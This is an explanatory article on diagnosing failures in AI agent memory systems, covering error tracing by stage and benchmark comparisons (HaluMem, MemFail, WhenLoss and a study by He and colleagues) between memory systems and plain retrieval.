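When a memory system scores below plain retrieval, the overall score does not show what went wrong. The system may have left a fact out of the store, recorded it with the wrong date, failed to find it, or passed it to a reader model that did not use it. Each fault needs a different repair, so a tester should trace a sample of wrong answers to the stage where each error began.

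### Four questions about a wrong answer

The tester follows the agent's steps in order and stops at the first "no":

1. Is the fact in the store?
2. Are its details intact?
3. Did the search return it?
4. Did the reader use it?

Garg and colleagues use a judge model to apply these questions to every fact that an answer needs. They call the four kinds of failure storage, summary, retrieval and reasoning errors.

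Suppose the user in the Leeds and Bristol history asks, "How many days after my move did I have the tooth filled?" An agent with a memory system answers 18, but the right answer is 21. The answer depends on two facts, and the tester finds a record of each in the store:

- Dr Okoye filled the user's tooth on 20 June 2026.
- The user moved to Bristol on 2 June 2026.

| Question | How the tester checks | The filling | The move |
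|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fact in the store? | Search every record, not just the top results | Yes | Yes |
| Are its details intact? | Compare the record with the user's message | Yes | No, the move was on 30 May |
| Did the search return it? | Read the list of records passed to the reader | Yes | |
| Did the reader use it? | Compare the answer with those records | Yes | |

The system corrupted the date when it wrote the record. The reader calculated correctly from what it received, so neither a better search nor a better reader would have helped.

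With plain retrieval, the same wrong answer would have a different cause. The store would hold the user's own words, "on Saturday", with the session date of 2 June. If the search returned that message and the agent still answered 18, the reader must have confused the session date with the date of the move, and the developer would need to change the answer prompt or the reader.

A tester who stops at the first "no" can miss a later fault, so the tester should correct the record by hand and ask again. If the agent now answers 21, the date was the only problem. The fourth question also matters when the evidence is complete, because reader models sometimes give stale answers even from gold evidence.

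An unanswerable question has no fact to trace, so the tester traces the invented answer instead. An agent might say, for example, that the user's brother is called Tom. If the store contains a record with that claim, the error arose in the writing stage. If the store mentions only Ana, the name came from the reader.

### Scoring the store as well as the answers

To ask the first two questions about thousands of facts, a tester needs an answer key for what the memory store should contain. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The test, first released in November 2025, has 20 imaginary users, 14,948 annotated facts and 3,467 questions. The medium version has about 160,000 tokens per user. The long version keeps the same facts and questions but adds unrelated material, such as mathematics problems, to reach about a million tokens. People checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7%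 of the annotations correct.

After each session, GPT-4o compares the system's new records with the key, checks whether the system has made the expected updates, and marks the answers to any questions about that point in the history. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the medium version and the second for the long one.

| System | Expected facts extracted | Accuracy of the records | Correct updates | Right answers |
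|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% / 81.9% | 59.6% / 43.8% | 62.1% / 65.3% | 67.2% / 64.4% |
| Zep | | | 47.3% / 37.4% | 55.5% / 50.2% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% / 2.2% | 61.9% / 41.3% | 24.5% / 1.5% | 54.7% / 32.4% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% / 53.0% | 60.8% / 29.7% | 16.4% / 17.0% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% / 3.2% | 60.9% / 46.0% | 25.5% / 1.5% | 53.0% / 28.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% / 6.2% | 32.3% / 25.6% | 5.2% / 4.1% | 35.3% / 33.6% |

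Zep has no extraction scores because it offered no way to list all the records from one session. A tester who wants to diagnose errors should check that a system has this function before choosing it.

Most of the update failures began earlier, at extraction, because a system cannot update a fact that it never stored. Chen and colleagues found that most systems missed more than half of the expected updates. All systems made a wrong update in fewer than 2% of cases, but this is weak evidence that they update facts accurately, because so few facts reached that step. The update score also depends on search, because the judge receives only the ten records that best match the updated fact. A correct update ranked eleventh therefore counts as missing.

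MemOS leads every column except accuracy, and some of the researchers are MemOS developers. Part of its lead comes from recording more, with 71,793 records for the medium version, more than four times as many as Mem0. It was also worse at keeping out false statements that the assistant made and the user never confirmed. It excluded 44.9% of these in the medium version and 28.9% in the long one, compared with 56.8% and 87.7% for Mem0. Mem0's figure for the long version is high because it recorded almost nothing there.

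Mem0 still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly in the long version, although its store held only 3.2% of the expected facts. The mix of questions helps explain this. Of the 3,467 questions, 828 (24%) are about details the user never supplied, so an agent with an empty store could score 24% by always saying that it doesn't know. Another 769 (22%) contain a false premise. According to Chen and colleagues, every system did comparatively well on both types. Losing facts mainly led Mem0 to refuse questions it should have answered, rather than to invent answers. As its store emptied, its share of missing answers rose from 27.8% to 54.6%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 19.2% to 17.3%.

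### How the design affects the kind of failure

HaluMem shows how much each system loses. *MemFail*, released in May 2026, gives a clearer view of why, because each of its tasks puts pressure on a particular step. Besides the task about absent people, it has three kinds of test:

| Task | What the agent is told | Question | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Someone does a thing only in certain circumstances | Would they do it now? | The record loses the condition |
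| Coexisting facts | The user likes fedoras, beanies and bucket hats, each mentioned separately | Which hats should I pack for mixed weather? | The search returns only some of them |
| Chains | Espresso leads to a phone call, which leads to planning a trip, and so on | What do I end up doing after an espresso? | The search misses later links |

In one case, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system recorded that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but lost the number. When asked whether Thorne would start an automaton at 5 out of 10, the agent replied "Probably not" and added that he might tinker. It could not give a firm "no" without the threshold.

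Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems with GPT-5-mini as both reader and judge. Each system had its own weakness:

- Mem0 stored short statements well but left details out of longer texts altogether. It did well on coexisting facts and poorly on chains.
- StructMem, which links facts in a graph, did well on chains and conditions but very badly on coexisting facts.
- A-Mem writes long descriptive notes. These preserved more detail but did not make related facts easier to find, and they used far more tokens.
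- SimpleMem compressed its records too much and lost conditions, a fault it shared with the others.

Retrieving 20 records instead of 5 helped with coexisting facts but did little elsewhere, since a search cannot restore a condition missing from the record. Changing the model that writes the store did not help, and stronger models sometimes lowered the score by writing wordier records. These results and Claude Opus 4.7's success at editing a plain text file in *MEME* suggest that a stronger writing model helps only if the system lets it keep the information it extracts.

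A baseline that stored each conversation unaltered often beat at least one memory system but almost never beat all four. It did best on conditions, where the exact wording matters, and worst on coexisting facts and chains. The baseline used only embedding search, so its results don't show how well a stronger search over the original text would do.

A missing fact is not always easy to tell from a damaged one. The judge is supposed to count a fact as stored if any trace of it remains, and to classify lost details as summary errors. Yet the paper lists as a storage error a case in which the record kept a cat's habit of watching birds from the windowsill and lost just the word "only", which is a summary error by the paper's own rule. When people checked 364 of the judge's classifications, they agreed with 98.4%, and every disagreement was between neighbouring stages. The sample contained no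 reasoning errors, so it does not show how well the judge recognises those. Apart from the absent-person task, each task has only about 100 questions per difficulty level, so small differences between systems mean little.

### Separating writing from search with four runs

A tester can also measure losses without inspecting individual records. Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, give the same reader four different inputs: the most recent 32,000 tokens of the history, the gold evidence, everything in the store, and only the records that the search returned. The last three give two measures:

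loss in writing = score with gold evidence − score with the whole store

loss in search = score with the whole store − score with the retrieved records

This works only if the reader can take in the whole store. Yu and colleagues limited the store to 5,000 tokens in their main test, about 4% of an average LongMemEval history, and then varied the limit. The score with gold evidence was 53%. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage points lost in writing and then in search, averaged over GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as readers.

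| Limit on the store | Latest raw text | Ordinary summaries | Summaries guided by likely questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 40 / 3 | 21 / 5 | 10 / 8 |
| 5,000 tokens | 31 / 4 | 9 / 6 | 4 / 7 |
| 10,000 tokens | 22 / 6 | 4 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| 20,000 tokens | 17 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 7 |

With a small store, ordinary summaries lost more facts during writing than during search. From 10,000 tokens, the same method lost more during search, so a diagnosis applies only to the store size tested. The raw-text column does not measure plain retrieval, because that system deleted its oldest text to stay within the limit and had lost most of the history before any question arrived.

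The last column shows the team's own method. For each session, a language model writes five questions that the user might ask later and keeps the evidence needed to answer them. With the 5,000-token limit, the store contained 70% of the names, dates and numbers in the correct answers, compared with 55% for ordinary summaries. Part of the gain came from using two model calls per session instead of one. With GPT-5.2 reading the whole store, accuracy was 46% for ordinary summaries, 48% when a second call refined them, and 51% for the guided method.

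Each measure rises with the fault it is meant to detect. When the researchers deleted stored records at random, the loss in writing grew, and when they replaced the best search results with poor ones, the loss in search grew. But the sizes of the losses depend on strict scoring, which counts an answer as right only if it contains the exact words of the key. This helps explain why the score was only 53% even with gold evidence. The researchers also rebuilt three of the comparison systems from published descriptions, so the results may not match those of the original software.

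### What processing a history gains and loses

In October 2026, He and colleagues compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval, question by question. They call the questions that only the memory system answers correctly its *memory benefit*, and the questions that only plain retrieval answers correctly its *memory tax*. The difference in accuracy is then

memory system − plain retrieval = benefit − tax.

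In their comparison of SimpleMem with plain retrieval on LongMemEval, for example, plain retrieval answered 388 of the 500 questions correctly with Qwen3.6-27B as the reader. SimpleMem missed 60 of those but correctly answered 40 that plain retrieval had missed, for a total of 368. The totals differ by only 20, but the two methods disagreed on 100 questions. Some of that disagreement would arise between any two searches, including two versions of plain retrieval that cut the text differently, so processing did not cause all 60 losses.

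The comparison covered LongMemEval, PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval. MINT-Eval tests whether an agent can track several changing things at once in conversations, code changes and Wikipedia revisions. Plain retrieval combined keyword and embedding search with reranking. A two-search version let the reader model write another query if the first results seemed insufficient.

| Test and reader | One search | Two searches | Best memory system | Full history |
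|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LongMemEval, short** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.2% | 72.2% | Mem-T, 71.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.6% | 81.4% | A-Mem, 79.4% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.0% | 90.0% | A-Mem and SimpleMem, 84.0% | 84.0% |
| **PersonaMem-v2** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.2% | 36.2% | Memory-R2, 38.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.8% | 48.7% | MemOS, 50.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.1% | 48.4% | LightMem, 45.9% | 43.6% |
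| **MINT-Eval** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.8% | 26.1% | Mem-T, 27.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6% | 33.1% | PlugMem, 33.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.9% | 34.5% | Mem-T, 38.4% | 39.7% |

Eleven systems, three tests and three readers give 99 comparisons. Memory systems beat the two-search retrieval baseline in nine of them, by at most 3.9 points and never on LongMemEval. They beat the one-search baseline in 22. The one-search baseline is the fairer test of plain retrieval, because a language model helps direct the second search.

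He and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on a sample of 100 LongMemEval questions to save money, so its eight-point gain from a second search represents eight questions. Its scores of 17.6% with no history and 92.8% with gold evidence cannot come from that sample, because 100 questions marked right or wrong would give whole-number percentages. Those two runs apparently used the full set, so their scores are not directly comparable with the rest.

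Small choices in plain retrieval could also have changed the conclusion. The main version kept messages whole unless they were very long. When the researchers instead cut the text into windows of 1,024 characters regardless of where messages ended, plain retrieval's LongMemEval score with Qwen3.6-27B fell from 77.6% to 69.4%. Nine of the eleven memory systems would have beaten that version. Memory systems are also sensitive to such choices. MemOS scored 45.6% on the same test with its default settings, which leave reranking off, and 76.6% with reranking on.

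### Lost in writing or harder to find

To measure how much information is lost when messages are written to memory, He and colleagues traced 500 sampled messages to the records made from them. MemoryOS preserved 98.4% of the messages in full, PlugMem 79.6% and Memory-R2 72.6%. They then removed search errors by giving the reader only the records that contained the needed evidence. On LongMemEval, the smallest reader still scored clearly lower with records from SimpleMem, OpenViking and Memory-R2 than with the original messages, so these systems lost some of the information when writing the records.

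MAGMA and LightMem showed the opposite pattern, scoring nearly as well when given the right records as with the original messages, but much lower in normal use. MAGMA had a record for every piece of gold evidence in LongMemEval but made the facts harder to find, and with Qwen3.6-27B it scored 13.2 points lower than two-search retrieval.

The researchers measured this by repeating each search, removing the records already returned, until all the evidence had appeared. Memory systems found the complete evidence in the first round less often than plain retrieval did. The researchers inspected individual cases and found three causes. Some systems split one message into several records, and a necessary record ranked far below the others. Some stored a fact inside a long profile or note. Others reworded the fact so that it no longer resembled the question.

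The same processing step could help with one question and hurt with another:

| What the system does | Where it helped | Where it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-R2 splits messages into short facts | It counted the four properties that a user had viewed | It dropped the amount of a $5 shop discount, and the agent answered $1 |
| PlugMem combines facts from several sessions | It calculated the average age of a family | It dated a festival to six weeks ago instead of three |
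| SimpleMem converts relative dates | It showed which of two farm jobs came first | It gave a bird sighting the date of the conversation |
| MAGMA rewrites requests to forget | The agent stopped suggesting science documentaries | The record repeated the hobby to be forgotten, and the agent recommended antique maps |

SimpleMem's mistake with the bird sighting is the same one that produced the answer of 18 days in the Leeds and Bristol history.

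Keeping the original text searchable prevented many of these losses. When He and colleagues searched the source history alongside SimpleMem's records and reranked the results together, SimpleMem's LongMemEval score rose from 73.6% to 82.8%. The number of questions that one-search retrieval answered correctly but SimpleMem missed fell from 60 to 26, and the number that only SimpleMem answered correctly rose from 40 to 52. The combination also scored slightly higher than two-search retrieval, which reached 81.4%. MemoryOS and Mem-T improved too, though by less on LongMemEval. These were first trials on three systems, but they agree with the results on LongMemEval-V2, where model-written records also worked best alongside the original text.

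Without that addition, the benefits required many tokens. For the 100 LongMemEval questions in the GPT-5.6 Luna sample, A-Mem used about 174 million tokens to build and maintain its stores. It answered 84 correctly, two more than one-search retrieval, which used no tokens for those steps.

### Weak systems or easy tests

Like BRIDGE's near parity with more elaborate systems, these results could mean either that the memory systems are poor or that the tests contain too many questions that need only one well-chosen sentence from the history.

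He and colleagues tested the second explanation with a very crude search that takes the two rarest words in the question and looks for pieces of the history that contain them, choosing at random among equal matches. With Qwen3.6-27B as the reader, this scored more than 50% on six of 15 memory tests, including 58.8% on LoCoMo and 68.2% on EverMemBench. Some of the EverMemBench score comes from lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice. HaluMem, where the search scored 52.5%, includes many questions that an agent can get right by declining to answer. Even so, a score of 60% on one of these tests is very weak evidence that a memory system works well.

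LongMemEval also leaves little room for improvement. Two-search retrieval came within 1.2 points of the gold-evidence score with Qwen3.5-4B and within 3.2 points with Qwen3.6-27B. Once a plain search has found nearly everything the reader can use, further processing can lower the score.

But easy tests cannot explain all the results. On PersonaMem-v2, gold evidence scored more than 20 points above plain retrieval with every reader, so a better memory could have raised scores considerably. No system beat two-search retrieval by more than two points. Systems also beat one-search retrieval about equally often on each test, with seven wins out of 33 on LongMemEval, eight on PersonaMem-v2 and seven on MINT-Eval. If easy questions were the only obstacle, the systems should have won more often on the harder tests.

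On MINT-Eval with GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem-T beat one-search retrieval by 8.5 points, while the largest lead on LongMemEval was two points. This suggests that current tests understate the value of processing, but also that most current systems lose too much information to benefit from a harder test.

Processed records of completed tasks also sometimes worked better than raw ones. He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B either two complete logs of similar tasks or lessons and procedures that a memory method had drawn from earlier work. The processed versions did better in nine of 24 comparisons. On 100 customer-service tasks, the best method, G-Memory, scored 78%, compared with 69% for the raw logs and 61% for no memory. On a simulated shopping site, however, the agent scored highest with no memory, at 45.9%, compared with 44.5% for the best memory method and 38.4% for the raw logs. The long logs seem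 to have hindered the agent there.

A plain-retrieval run can change how we interpret a detailed diagnosis. The HaluMem comparison did not include one, and MemOS led it with 67.2% on the medium version. He et al. later scored 79.9% on that version with plain retrieval. They used a newer reader and a different judge, so the gap does not measure the harm done by processing, but it shows that leading at nearly every stage of a test does not establish that those stages are worth having.
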